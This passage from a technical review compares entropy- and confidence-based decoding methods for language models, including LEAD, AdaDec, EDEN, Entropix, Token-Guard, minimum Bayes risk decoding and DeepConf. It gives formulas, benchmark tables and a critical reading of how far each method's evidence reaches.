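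Normally, the model's input for the next step is the embedding of the token it just chose, a list of numbers that represents the token. When entropy is high, LEAD feeds in an average of all token embeddings, weighted by probability. If the model is naming the capital of Australia, the average could be 60% Canberra, 25% Sydney and 15% Melbourne. When entropy falls, the model returns to ordinary tokens. The threshold for switching is the entropy at the last switch. LEAD must stay in the ordinary mode for a minimum number of steps before switching again, and it allows up to five switches by default.

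At the start of each uncertain phase, LEAD also mixes in a "visual anchor", the average embedding of the special tokens that mark an image in the input. The anchor is meant to direct the model's attention back to the picture, since Xu and colleagues found that false high-entropy tokens drew less on the image than correct ones. It contains no information about the particular image.

Xu and colleagues tested five models with about 7 billion parameters each. On MMHalu, a hallucination test scored from 0 to 6, all five improved, by 0.17 to 0.28 points. Results without the anchor, available for two of the models, show how much each part contributed:

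| Model and test | Ordinary decoding | Blended embeddings only | With the visual anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision, MMHalu score | 3.52 | 3.59 | 3.80 |
| R1-Onevision, VStar accuracy | 66.5% | 67.5% | 71.2% |
| Vision-R1, MMHalu score | 3.64 | 3.69 | 3.89 |
| Vision-R1, VStar accuracy | 78.5% | 79.1% | 81.7% |

In these tests, the anchor accounts for at least three quarters of the gain. Keeping several words open contributes little by itself.

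For R1-Onevision, Xu and colleagues also compared LEAD with three existing methods. Visual contrastive decoding, which subtracts the model's prediction for a distorted image, scored 3.55 on MMHalu. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) explains that without visual detail, the model tends to predict objects that usually occur together, so the subtraction should remove that bias. MemVR and SID scored 3.69 and 3.70, higher than blended embeddings alone but lower than the full LEAD method. LEAD's moving threshold did better than fixed thresholds, which suggests that timing matters. But the anchor always appeared at the start of an uncertain phase, so the results do not show how much it would have helped at other moments.

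## Experiments that search further at uncertain steps

A decoder that reweights tokens still chooses each one before generating the text that follows it. Search methods first generate several continuations, then keep the one with the best score. In the usual design, the decoder searches only when token entropy rises above a threshold and decodes greedily otherwise. Most steps in a text are nearly certain, so this should take much less compute than running beam search throughout.

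The design works only if entropy is high at the steps that matter, but entropy is often high just because several wordings would work. *Entropy-Tree (2026)* branches at high-entropy tokens but uses the model's attention weights to filter out words such as "the" and "it". *ARES (2025)* reports that entropy averaged over four to eight tokens locates critical reasoning steps better than the entropy of a single token, while windows of 16 to 32 tokens dilute the signal. *EAGer (2025)* treats peaks in entropy as a sign that a problem is hard and should get more computation.

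### Looking ahead in code

Code is convenient for testing search because running a program shows whether it works. In *AdaDec*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) first examined why greedy decoding fails. They had DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B write programs for the 164 short Python problems in HumanEval. In the programs that failed, they found 46 points where the code first departed from the correct logic, for example by returning a result where a loop was needed. The median entropy was 1.26 at these points, compared with 0.03 at other steps, and the right token was often ranked second or third.

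They also fed reference solutions to nine models, one token at a time, and recorded the next reference token's position in each model's ranking. The rank correlation between entropy and this position was 0.46 to 0.52, so the reference token tended to be further down the list when entropy was high. This is limited evidence of errors, because a reference solution is only one of many correct programs, and a model that ranks a different variable name first hasn't made a mistake.

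AdaDec sets a separate threshold for each model. It fits a logistic regression that predicts, from entropy $H$ alone, the probability that the top token matches the reference:

$$P(\text{match} \mid H) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 H)}}$$

The researchers then look for the probability cutoff $p^*$ that classifies the most validation steps correctly, and convert it into an entropy threshold:

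$$\tau = \frac{\ln\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} - \beta_0}{\beta_1}$$

For example, if $\beta_0 = 3$, $\beta_1 = -2.5$ and $p^* = 0.5$, the decoder would pause when the entropy exceeds 1.2. The learned thresholds ranged from 0.62 to 1.32.

He et al. report an average F1 score of 0.94 for this classifier, but most of that comes from easy cases. For DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, the top token matched the reference at about 89% of steps, so a rule that never paused would be right that often, compared with 91% for the learned threshold. The published precision and recall imply that the threshold flags only about 36% of the steps where the top token differs from the reference.

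When AdaDec pauses, it takes the three most probable tokens and extends each greedily by up to five more tokens. It scores each candidate by the length-normalized log probability of the candidate and its continuation together.

Suppose the model gives "return" a probability of 0.45 and "for" 0.35. Each of the next five tokens has a probability of 0.6 after "return" and 0.9 after "for". The six tokens starting with "return" have an average log-probability of −0.56, and those starting with "for" have −0.26, so AdaDec outputs "for". The lookahead favours tokens that the model can continue with high probability. These often lead to correct code, but they can also lead to a familiar pattern that doesn't fit the task.

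These are averages over the nine models, which have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. MBPP+ contains basic Python problems, and DevEval asks for functions that fit into existing software projects:

| Test | Greedy | Beam search, width 3 | AdaDec |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, programs passing | 55.3% | 58.3% | 58.9% |
| HumanEval+, seconds per problem | 6.4 | 13.7 | 7.1 |
| MBPP+, programs passing | 44.9% | 48.9% | 52.6% |
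| MBPP+, seconds per problem | 2.9 | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| DevEval, programs passing | 12.0% | 13.5% | 16.6% |
| DevEval, seconds per problem | 20.4 | 45.1 | 27.9 |

AdaDec paused at about 7% of steps and was faster than beam search on every test. On HumanEval+, its average lead over beam search was less than one problem out of 164, and beam search did better with four of the nine models. The lead was larger on the other two tests.

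The gains on MBPP+ came mostly from the four Qwen3 models, which improved on greedy decoding by an average of 13.7 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for the five models built for code. Qwen3's greedy scores look odd, since the 8-billion-parameter version passed fewer problems (29%) than the 4-billion version (40%). He and colleagues observe that greedy decoding sometimes produces loops or rambling output, and that AdaDec can prevent this. Some of the largest gains may therefore come from preventing broken outputs, which is useful but different from correcting a plausible program with a hidden mistake.

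One problem is to check whether a dictionary's keys are all lower-case text or all upper-case text. The program produced by greedy decoding treated every key as text and failed when a key was a number. At a step with an entropy of 2.20, AdaDec chose a continuation that first checked the type of each key.

### A number of branches that grows with entropy

AdaDec either pauses or doesn't. EDEN instead varies how many branches it opens. Evans, Ganesh and Ardon (2026), in *Entropy-informed Decoding*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, give this rule for the number of branches at step $t$:

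$$B_t = \max\left(1, \left\lfloor B_{\max}\,\frac{H_t}{\ln |V|} \right\rfloor\right)$$

The brackets mean rounding down, and $B_{\max}$ is 5 in the main experiments. Llama 3.2 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, whose natural logarithm is 11.8. An entropy of 5 nats therefore gives a normalized entropy of 0.43. Multiplying that by 5 gives 2.1, so EDEN opens two branches. EDEN adds each new token's log probability to its text's running score, adjusts for length and keeps at most the five best texts. It drops any text that could no longer beat the best one found, even if every remaining token had a probability of 1.

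This rule should rarely branch. A second branch requires an entropy of 4.7 nats, the entropy of 110 equally likely tokens. Three quarters of the points where DeepSeek-Coder's programs went wrong had an entropy of about 2 or less. Yet EDEN used up to 1,018 expansions (extensions of a text by one token) per problem, with answers limited to 400 tokens, so it must have branched often. The experiments may have normalized entropy over fewer candidates, which Evans and colleagues allow. With 20 candidates, an entropy of 2 nats gives three branches.

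They tested EDEN mainly on the post-trained Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. Besides GSM8K and HumanEval, they used MATH500, another mathematics test, and SciBench, which has college-level science problems with answers that a program can check:

| Test | Greedy | Best of five samples | Beam search, width 3 | EDEN | EDEN's expansions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73.5% | 78.2% | 81.5% | 80.5% | 598 |
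| MATH500 | 27.4% | 28.2% | 29.2% | 32.8% | 840 |
| HumanEval | 27.0% | 27.0% | 28.8% | 31.3% | 965 |
| SciBench | 4.9% | 5.2% | 6.9% | 7.4% | 1,018 |

On GSM8K, both kinds of search clearly beat greedy decoding. EDEN's leads over beam search on the other three tests are within the margins of error, which are about 4 points on MATH500 and 7 on HumanEval. A statistical model that combined the four tests gave EDEN a 78% probability of being better than beam search overall. Results were more favourable to EDEN with the 2-billion-parameter Granite model, where it scored 73% on GSM8K against 69% for beam search, and 31% on MATH500 against 27%. With a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, the two methods scored within a point of each other.

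### What EDEN's guarantee covers

Evans and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions, dividing a fixed amount of computation according to entropy works better than dividing it equally. They measure success by regret, the score lost by not choosing the best continuation, where the score is log probability. If $m_t$ is the computation spent at step $t$, they bound the chance of a wrong choice there by a quantity of the form

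$$A_t\,e^{-\kappa_t m_t}.$$

$A_t$ grows with the number of plausible candidates, and $\kappa_t$, the rate at which extra computation reduces the error, is lower when the candidates are close. High entropy is supposed to mean a larger $A_t$ and a smaller $\kappa_t$, so the theorem implies that uncertain steps should get more computation.

The proof assumes that the decoder's estimates of each candidate's value are noisy and that more computation reduces the noise. It also assumes that similar predictions for the next token lead to similar values later. Evans and colleagues tested the second assumption by slightly altering the numerical representations of 100 prompts, a much gentler change than replacing one word with another. The first assumption fits EDEN loosely, because another branch in EDEN adds a new candidate, while in the theory it improves the estimates of existing candidates.

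The conclusion also holds only if the budget is large enough. Suppose an easy step has an error bound of $e^{-m}$ and an uncertain one has $2e^{-0.05m}$, where $m$ is the number of units of computation given to that step. With two units available, giving both to the easy step makes the total error bound 2.14, giving one to each makes it 2.27, and giving both to the uncertain step makes it 2.81. The uncertain step's bound falls so slowly that computation lowers the total more when it goes to the easy step. With a much larger budget, the uncertain step should get the larger share.

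A second result gives an explicit limit on total regret over $T$ steps:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \le G\,P_{\max} \sum_{t=1}^{T} e^{-c\,m_t\,\Delta_{\min}^2}$$

Here $G$ is the largest regret possible at one step, $P_{\max}$ the largest effective number of candidates, $\Delta_{\min}$ the smallest gap between the best candidate and its rivals, and $c$ a constant. The limit requires a positive gap at every step, so it doesn't apply when wordings tie for best. It also doesn't support adaptive branching by itself, because the same $\Delta_{\min}$ applies to every step and the sum is therefore smallest when every step gets equal computation.

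Even where the assumptions hold, the guarantee is only about finding more probable text, which may not be truer. Evans and colleagues say they aim to use the model's own confidence, without aligning its probabilities with external truth. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning (2025)* similarly notes that a decoder that adjusts the logits to reduce entropy at each step works best when confidence is correlated with correctness.

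Using a different score can change which answers the search favors. When Evans and colleagues added a bonus from a model trained to judge mathematical reasoning, accuracy on 50 problems from MATH500 rose from 32% to 36%. That is only two more problems, but such a judge can supply information that the original model's probabilities lack.

### Entropix

Much of the popular interest in these methods came from Entropix, an open-source project that appeared in 2024. It combines entropy with varentropy, which measures how much the surprise of individual tokens varies around its average:

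$$\text{varentropy} = \sum_v p_v\,(-\ln p_v - H)^2$$

Kellogg (2024), in *What is entropix doing?*, describes four responses:

| Entropy | Varentropy | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Take the most probable token |
| High | Low | Insert a pause or a prompt to reason step by step |
| Low | High | Follow several branches and compare them |
| High | High | Sample again |

*DTS (2025)* also branches where entropy is low and varentropy is high, on the grounds that this combination signals competition between lines of reasoning. The formula only partly supports that reading. Two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each compete as closely as possible, but the varentropy is zero because they are equally surprising. If one token has a probability of 0.9 and a thousand others split the remaining 0.1 equally, entropy is only 1.0 but varentropy is 7.5. High varentropy can therefore come from a long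 list of unlikely tokens rather than from competing lines of reasoning.

Hardly any evaluation of Entropix exists. In the project's code repository, *entropix*, xjdr-alt called the initial results "incredible" but gave no figures, and warned that the software was unfinished and unstable. In October 2024, Kellogg noted in *Why is entropix important?* that there was no paper and that the claimed gains came from posts on X with an unspecified baseline. In one widely shared example, a model with a billion parameters correctly decided that 9.9 is larger than 9.11 after adding 0.1 to both numbers for no clear reason, but a single correct answer is very weak evidence of how often a method works.

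*cybernetic entropy control*, a forum post, describes a controller that continuously adjusts sampling settings according to entropy, and reports an early result of 3% higher accuracy on a mathematics test. *Entropy-based Exploration Conduction for Multi-step Reasoning (2025)* used entropy, a variance measure or both to decide whether to continue a line of reasoning, branch or stop, and compared these options on four datasets. With entropy alone, the model tended to stop too early on some problems. These experiments suggest that a second signal may help, but they did not test Entropix itself.

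Kellogg also argued that hallucination is a problem of behaviour rather than knowledge, because the model has to continue even when it is uncertain. That describes some errors well, but Entropix can't correct a wrong answer given with low entropy and low varentropy, because in that case it takes the top token.

### Going back to revise

High entropy can also mean that an earlier choice was wrong. In the example that introduced greedy decoding, the decoder picks A, which has a probability of 0.6, and misses the better text that begins with B. The problem shows only at the next step, where no token has a probability above 0.4. Branching at that step is too late to recover B.

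Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Reflection-Window Decoding*. When greedy text first becomes less probable than the best text of the same length, the mistake lies at an earlier step, and the probability of the current top token is below a limit. In the example, the limit is the probability of the better text divided by the probability of A, $0.36/0.6 = 0.6$, and the top token after A has a probability of only 0.4. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because low probability may also mean that several continuations are good.

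Their decoder checks the last four tokens. If all four had an entropy above 0.5, it discards them and generates four new ones by beam search with a width of four. Requiring all four to be uncertain keeps the decoder from reacting to every isolated choice of wording. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the decoder replaced about 4% to 6% of the tokens that Llama 3.1 8B generated.

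*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo and Guo, 2026) also returns to uncertain steps, but uses random sampling. Its method repeatedly proposes rewriting a stretch of text near a high-entropy token, then accepts or rejects the change in a way that favours answers to which the model assigns higher probability. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it reached 75.8% on MATH500 and 62.2% on HumanEval, the best or joint-best results in the paper's comparison, and ran up to 12.6 times as fast as a version that ignores entropy. The accuracy results show that searching for more probable text can work well in mathematics and code, but they don't show that it would also work for facts.

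### Results on factual questions

MMLU mixes factual knowledge with reasoning, and there the extra search achieved almost nothing over greedy decoding. Tang and colleagues report these accuracies for Phi-3 Medium, a model with 14 billion parameters:

| Decoder | Science and mathematics | Humanities | All subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 78.40% | 71.92% | 78.14% |
| Beam search, width 4 | 78.62% | 68.65% | 76.44% |
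| Reflection window | 79.06% | 71.98% | 78.15% |

Beam search usually finds more probable text than greedy decoding, but here it was less accurate overall, with the largest loss in the humanities. This is direct evidence that more probable text is not always truer. The reflection window avoided the loss mainly by using beam search sparingly.

The method looks better against random sampling. With Phi-3 Medium, it raised accuracy from 71.97% to 74.73%, and three other models gained between 0.6 and 0.9 points. But greedy decoding achieved 78.14% with Phi-3 Medium without any search. Replacing some randomly sampled tokens with beam search results makes the decoder less random, which may explain most of the gain. In a conversation test, a GPT-4o judge rated the reflection window above greedy decoding in 67% of cases, but the ratings covered coherence and style as well as correctness.

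Zhu, Rong and Luo (2026), in *Token-Guard*, aim more directly at hallucination. Their signal isn't entropy. For each candidate token, they compare its hidden state $h$ with the average hidden state $\bar h$ of the earlier tokens and combine this similarity with the token's probability:

$$F = 0.6\,\cos(h, \bar h) + 0.4\,p$$

A candidate passes if $F$ is at least 0.4. Even a token with a probability near zero passes if its similarity is above about 0.67. If "Sydney" and "Canberra" have similar hidden states in a sentence about Australian cities, the similarity term will hardly separate them. The term is better suited to detecting off-topic words than wrong names that fit the topic.

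Token-Guard then groups the accepted tokens into segments and scores each segment for the quality of its tokens, the smoothness of its hidden states and its similarity to the prompt. It accepts segments that score at least 0.75 and discards those below 0.55. In segments that score between these thresholds, it finds the weakest token and rewrites it together with its two neighbours, up to three times. Finally, it assembles segments into a complete answer. If the overall score is too low, it tries again or replies that it cannot answer.

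The tests cover seven sets of questions, mostly with a supplied passage, such as a financial report or an account of a football game. They therefore measure reading and faithfulness more than recall. The score is F1, which counts the words an answer shares with the reference. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with costs averaged over four of the sets:

| Method | Average F1 | Tokens per question | Seconds per question |
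|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 34.6 | 777 | 10 |
| Tree of Thought (branching lines of reasoning) | 33.3 | 3,537 | 54 |
| Guided Decoding (search with self-evaluation) | 34.7 | 15,295 | 119 |
| Token-Guard | 51.0 | 12,113 | 113 |

Token-Guard scored 16 points higher than Guided Decoding with similar computation, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the result. But F1 measures word overlap, which rewards short answers, and Token-Guard's prompt requires a fixed answer format. Without that prompt, its F1 on questions about history passages fell from 68.5 to 55.2, slightly below Guided Decoding's 56.0. On RAGTruth, which has longer answers, it fell from 43.9 to 32.5 but stayed well above Guided Decoding's 22.2. Removing the token score lowered F1 more on both sets, so this signal does seem to help.

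Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that Token-Guard can't supply missing knowledge, and its gains with Qwen3 8B were smaller on medical questions. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it scored 15.7 on RAGTruth, against 32.7 for step-by-step reasoning. None of these tests required models to recall obscure facts without a passage, where a decoder that corrects factual errors would be most useful.

### Did every method get equal computation?

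The comparisons with greedy decoding are unequal because AdaDec uses more computation. It may run about 15 extra model steps at each pause, five for each of three candidates. At a pause rate of 7%, that adds about one step per token, roughly doubling the total. The running time rises much less, partly because AdaDec sometimes avoids the rambling outputs that greedy decoding produces. Beam search with a width of three needs about three steps per token, so AdaDec's advantage over it doesn't come from extra computation. A beam width of two would have matched AdaDec's computation more closely.

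EDEN's comparison with beam search is harder to judge. Evans and colleagues list 1,200 expansions for beam search on every test, which is exactly three beams times the 400-token limit. This looks like a maximum rather than a measured count, so the savings may be smaller when solutions are short. They also varied the width of both methods on HumanEval and found that EDEN was more accurate for the same number of expansions, which is a fairer test than a single setting. But the number of expansions doesn't determine running time by itself, because graphics processors work fastest on batches of equal size, and these are harder to form when the number of branches changes at every step.

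Sampling several complete answers and voting among them is another way to use the same computation. EDEN scored higher than voting among five answers on all four tests, by 1.8 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MATH500, although five samples can use up to 2,000 tokens. He et al. did not compare AdaDec with voting.

More search does not always help. Lowering the entropy threshold by 0.5 for one model made AdaDec pause at 7.8% of steps instead of 2.8%, and its score on HumanEval+ fell from 65.2% to 63.4%. Looking more than five tokens ahead also gave slightly lower scores. These differences amount to three problems or fewer, so they could be due to chance. Comparing AdaDec with a decoder that pauses equally often at random steps would show more clearly how much of the gain comes from using entropy to choose where to pause and how much comes from looking ahead at all.

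## Experiments that choose among several complete answers

A system that generates several complete answers can compare finished texts, whereas a search at uncertain steps scores a text before it is finished. When the answers are short and easy to compare, the system can choose one by counting how often each occurs, without using token probabilities.

### Voting on the final answer

The simplest method is majority voting, also called self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and other researchers introduced for step-by-step reasoning in 2022. The system samples several reasoning traces, extracts the final answer $a_t$ from each trace $t$, and returns the answer $a$ with the most votes:

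$$V(a) = \sum_{t \in T} \mathbf{1}[a_t = a]$$

Here $T$ is the set of traces, and the bracket counts 1 when trace $t$ ends in $a$ and 0 otherwise.

Majority voting improves accuracy on questions where the model's most common answer is right and lowers it on the others. Despite the name, the winner only needs more votes than any other answer, so a right answer can win with a modest share of the traces if the wrong answers differ from one another, as in the mathematics tests by Nakkiran and colleagues. But if 40% of the traces reach the right answer and 50% make the same mistake, a vote among several hundred traces is almost always wrong, whereas a single trace is right 40% of the time.

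Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, tested voting with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, on the 30 problems of the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. Voting among 512 reasoning traces raised accuracy to 97.0%, from 91.8% for a single trace. The vote used about 323 million tokens for the 30 problems, or roughly 21,000 per trace.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

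Counting votes is little use for translations or summaries, because two good ones almost never match word for word. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, which dates from work on machine translation in 2002, replaces the count with a degree of similarity. It returns the candidate that is most similar, on average, to the others:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y' \in \mathcal{H}} \sum_{y \in \mathcal{H}} u(y, y')$$

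$\mathcal{H}$ is the set of sampled answers, and the utility $u$ measures how similar two texts are. The name comes from decision theory. The samples are treated as possible right answers, and the rule picks the candidate with the smallest expected loss. If $u$ is 1 for two texts with the same final answer and 0 otherwise, the rule becomes majority voting.

Suppose a model produces three translations of a sentence, and a similarity model compares them:

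| Candidate | With A | With B | With C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The court moved the hearing to Tuesday" | – | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| B: "The court has postponed the hearing until Tuesday" | 0.9 | – | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| C: "The court held the hearing on Tuesday" | 0.6 | 0.5 | – | 0.55 |

A plain vote would end in a three-way tie. Minimum Bayes risk decoding returns A, even if C is the most probable string, but the result depends on the utility. A utility based only on shared words would rate C slightly closer to A than B is, because A shares five words with each and C is shorter. If two of the three translations contained the same mistake, the method would probably return one of those two.

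### Ranking replies by certainty

*Sequence-Level Certainty Reduces Hallucination in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of this approach against hallucination. It studied dialogue models that receive a passage of text and a conversation, and counted a reply as hallucinated if the passage did not support it. The system samples five replies and returns the most certain one, by one of two measures. The first is the length-normalized log probability. The second is the sum of the probabilities that a reply and each of the other candidates entail each other, which amounts to minimum Bayes risk decoding with entailment as the utility.

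These are the percentages of faithful replies for GPT2-small, a model with 117 million parameters, on three dialogue datasets:

| Decoder | FaithDial | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling, one reply | 91.2 | 38.3 | 14.6 |
| Most probable of five | 97.6 | 50.0 | 16.7 |
| Most agreement among five | 95.7 | 40.8 | 15.1 |

Both measures correlated only weakly with hallucination (absolute correlation at most 0.27), but choosing the best of five replies still removed most of the unfaithful ones on FaithDial. Xiao and Wang's beam search, which penalizes uncertain tokens, did not help on this dataset. It gave 65.0% faithful replies, compared with 66.0% for ordinary beam search. Ranking complete replies from beam search by probability, as Wan and colleagues did, raised this to 73.9%.

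A trained classifier scored the replies only on faithfulness. A reply that merely repeated the passage would have scored well, so the ranking may have made some conversations duller.

### Uncertainty about the model's weights

All the candidates so far come from one set of weights, so they don't show what the same model would have written after slightly different training. Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, a paper at ICLR, bring in this epistemic uncertainty by averaging over many plausible sets of weights $\theta$:

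$$p_\Theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}\,[\,p_\theta(y \mid x)\,]$$

Here $q$ is a probability distribution over weights. In practice the system draws a few sets of weights from $q$, usually four, samples answers with each, and applies the minimum Bayes risk formula to the pooled answers. If only one of the four copies of the model tends to produce a statement, answers containing it will be similar to few others in the pool.

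The researchers obtained $q$ in two ways. A training method called IVON learns a mean and a variance for every weight, so a single training run can supply any number of copies. A deep ensemble uses four separate training runs. When they fine-tuned Gemma 2B, which has two billion parameters, they learned a distribution for only about 0.9 million added weights and kept the rest fixed. This makes the calculation feasible but leaves out uncertainty about what the original model learned.

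Pooling also requires many comparisons. Four copies with ten answers each give 40 answers and 1,600 comparisons. Comparing each answer only with answers from the same copy reduces this to 400. Another version averages the copies' probabilities for every token and samples from the average, but it has to run all the copies at once.

Daheim and colleagues tested Gemma 2B on translation, summaries, descriptions generated from data, and rating how similar two sentences are. The table compares the pooled version with minimum Bayes risk decoding from a single model, using equally many comparisons. Besides COMET, the measures are LaBSE, which compares the meaning of a translation with that of its source to detect hallucination, and FactCC, which checks summaries against the article:

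| Task and measure | One model, ordinary training | One model, IVON | Four copies, IVON | Four training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, COMET | 76.6 | 76.6 | 77.4 | 77.9 |
| English to German, LaBSE | 83.5 | 83.5 | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| Turkish to English, COMET | 78.2 | 78.4 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| News summaries, FactCC | 27.5 | 23.6 | 26.1 | 27.4 |

The translation gains are small but consistent, and the version with four IVON copies needed no extra training or decoding time. The results for summaries are weaker. The single IVON model was less factual than the ordinary one, and pooling mostly made up for that loss. The only version that beat ordinary training used four training runs and compared answers within each copy, scoring 32.9.

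The gain without extra computation also disappeared when the researchers trained smaller translation models from scratch. On English-to-German translation with beam search, four IVON copies scored 75.2 on COMET, the same as a single model with equal computation, while four models from separate training runs scored 76.0. The gains were larger when the copies' outputs differed more, and copies from a single run may differ too little.

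The method also works with unrelated models, because it needs only their text. In a German-to-English test, the COMET score was 80.2 for a single model, 81.6 for two models pooled and 83.1 for three. The single-model score is an average over models with ten candidates each, while the pools had 20 or 30, so some of the gain may come from having more candidates and from including the best model.

The system can also use the similarity scores to decide when to abstain, withholding its output if the candidates have little in common. On another German-to-English dataset, the total similarity among all candidates was a slightly better guide than the similarity of the chosen candidate to the rest. With randomly sampled candidates, even a single model's scores were useful, and adding copies of the model improved them. A single model's scores failed completely when the candidates came from beam search,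 probably because beam search returns near-copies of one translation whether or not it is right. Fadeeva and colleagues found beam search better for measuring agreement, but their answers were a few words long and they weighted each candidate by its probability.

### How DeepConf scores a reasoning trace

Majority voting gives every trace the same vote, however uncertain the model was while writing it. DeepConf, the method Fu and colleagues introduced in August 2025, uses token probabilities to decide which traces may vote and how much each vote counts. It starts with a confidence score for each token position $i$:

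$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P_i(j)$$

$P_i(j)$ is the probability of the $j$-th most probable token at that position. The minus sign makes low probabilities produce high confidence, because when the model strongly favours one token, the other top tokens have tiny probabilities that dominate the average. With $k$ at 3, probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 give a confidence of 1.26, while 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 3.08. The score keeps rising even when the model is already almost certain. At 0.9998, 0.0001 and 0.0001 it is 6.14, so routine tokens can contribute a great deal to an average over tokens.

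An average over 20,000 tokens can also hide a stretch where the reasoning broke down. Fu and colleagues therefore compute group confidence, the average over a sliding window of, for example, 2,048 tokens. From these windows they derive several scores for a whole trace:

- Lowest group confidence is the value of the least confident window.
- Bottom-10% confidence is the average of the least confident tenth of the windows.
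- Tail confidence is the average over the last 2,048 tokens, where the model reaches its conclusion.

They observed that runs of low-confidence words such as "wait" and "think again" tend to precede errors. But when they kept only the traces with the highest confidence in their first tenth, average accuracy over 23 combinations of model and test fell from 83.0% to 81.9%.

The weighted vote replaces each count of 1 with the trace's confidence $C_t$:

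$$V(a) = \sum_{t \in T} C_t\,\mathbf{1}[a_t = a]$$

Before the vote, the system can also keep only the most confident 90% or 10% of traces. With 512 traces, the 10% filter leaves about 51.

Weighting votes by confidence alone barely changes accuracy. Over the same 23 combinations, Fu and colleagues found an average accuracy of 83.0% with a plain vote, 83.0% with votes weighted by average confidence and 83.2% with votes weighted by tail confidence. Keeping only the top 10% of traces by tail confidence raised it to 84.5%. Weighting probably has so little effect because traces for the same problem have fairly similar confidence scores, so the weights can only change the result of a close vote.

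### Where filtering helps and where it hurts

The averages conceal large differences between models and tests. These are accuracy percentages with 512 traces and tail confidence. HMMT is another mathematics competition with 30 problems, and DeepSeek-8B is a Qwen3 model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1:

| Model and test | One trace | Majority vote | Top 90% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8 | 97.0 | 97.8 | 99.9 |
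| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 68 | 82.6 | 82.7 | 75.7 |

The 99.9% became the paper's headline result, but the improvement over voting is less than one problem out of 30. Fu and colleagues averaged 64 runs, all of which drew traces from the same pool of 4,096 per problem. Repeating the draw makes the figure precise for these problems but gives little evidence about others. The 99.9% also came from the best of several versions. With other confidence measures, the 10% filter scored between 97.4% and 99.4% on the same problems.

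On HMMT 2025, the same filter lowered the same model's accuracy by the equivalent of more than one problem. With average confidence instead of tail confidence, accuracy fell to 80.3%, barely above that of a single trace.

Filtering can turn a correct majority into a wrong answer if the wrong traces are more confident. Suppose 400 of 512 traces reach the right answer and 112 share one mistake, so the plain vote is right. If filtering keeps only the 51 most confident traces and 30 of them are wrong, the filtered vote is wrong. Weighting all 512 votes by confidence would reverse the result only if the wrong traces were on average more than 3.5 times as confident as the right ones. A wrong trace might well be more confident if it follows a familiar method that doesn't fit the problem, while the right solution requires hesitation and checking.

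Fu and colleagues also report results for lowest group confidence on five models and four competitions. Majority voting added about 10.4 percentage points to the accuracy of a single trace. Keeping only the top 10% of traces by confidence added another 1.2 points on average, with gains of up to 9.4 points in 12 of the 20 model-competition combinations and losses of up to 4.7 in the other eight. Keeping the top 90% added 0.2 points on average and never lowered accuracy by more than 0.2. So about nine tenths of the total improvement came from sampling many answers, and at most one tenth from the confidence scores.

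### Stopping traces early

DeepConf can also save computation by abandoning traces early. For each problem, the system first writes 16 full traces and sets a threshold for lowest group confidence that only the top 10% of them would pass. It then abandons any later trace as soon as the confidence of one of its windows falls below the threshold. Sampling ends when one answer has 95% of the weighted vote or the system has started 512 traces. A more cautious version sets the threshold so that 90% of the first traces would pass.

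With GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, the stricter version used 84.7% fewer tokens than a vote among 512 complete traces and reached 97.9% accuracy, compared with 97.1% for the vote. The 99.9% result came from a separate experiment that generated all 512 traces in full, so it saved no tokens.

Much of DeepConf's token saving comes from stopping once the answers agree, which does not require token probabilities. With Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, the full vote used 200 million tokens. Abandoning low-confidence traces reduced this to 140 million, and stopping at 95% agreement reduced it further to 66 million. In the cautious version, abandoning traces saved only 6 million tokens, while stopping at agreement saved 106 million. Earlier methods also stopped a plain vote once the answers agreed, so comparing DeepConf with a vote that always uses 512 traces exaggerates what the confidence scores contribute.

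### Independent tests of DeepConf

Three papers from 2026 tested DeepConf with smaller budgets and on other kinds of task. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, used a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with 128 traces per question. Each test set had 300 questions, so one question is worth 0.3 percentage points:

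| Method | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU (science and mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 93.3 | 94.7 | 81.7 |
| Tail confidence, top 90% | 93.7 | 94.7 | 82.0 |
| Tail confidence, top 10% | 92.3 | 93.7 | 74.7 |
| NeuralConf | 94.1 | 94.9 | 82.4 |

The mild filter changed the score by at most one question, while the strict one lowered it by 21 questions on MMLU. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to the smaller budget, since keeping 10% of 128 traces leaves only about 13 votes. This may partly explain the loss, but wrong traces can also agree easily on MMLU because its questions offer few wrong options. A vote among 13 randomly chosen traces would show how much of the loss comes from having fewer votes and how much from favouring confident traces.

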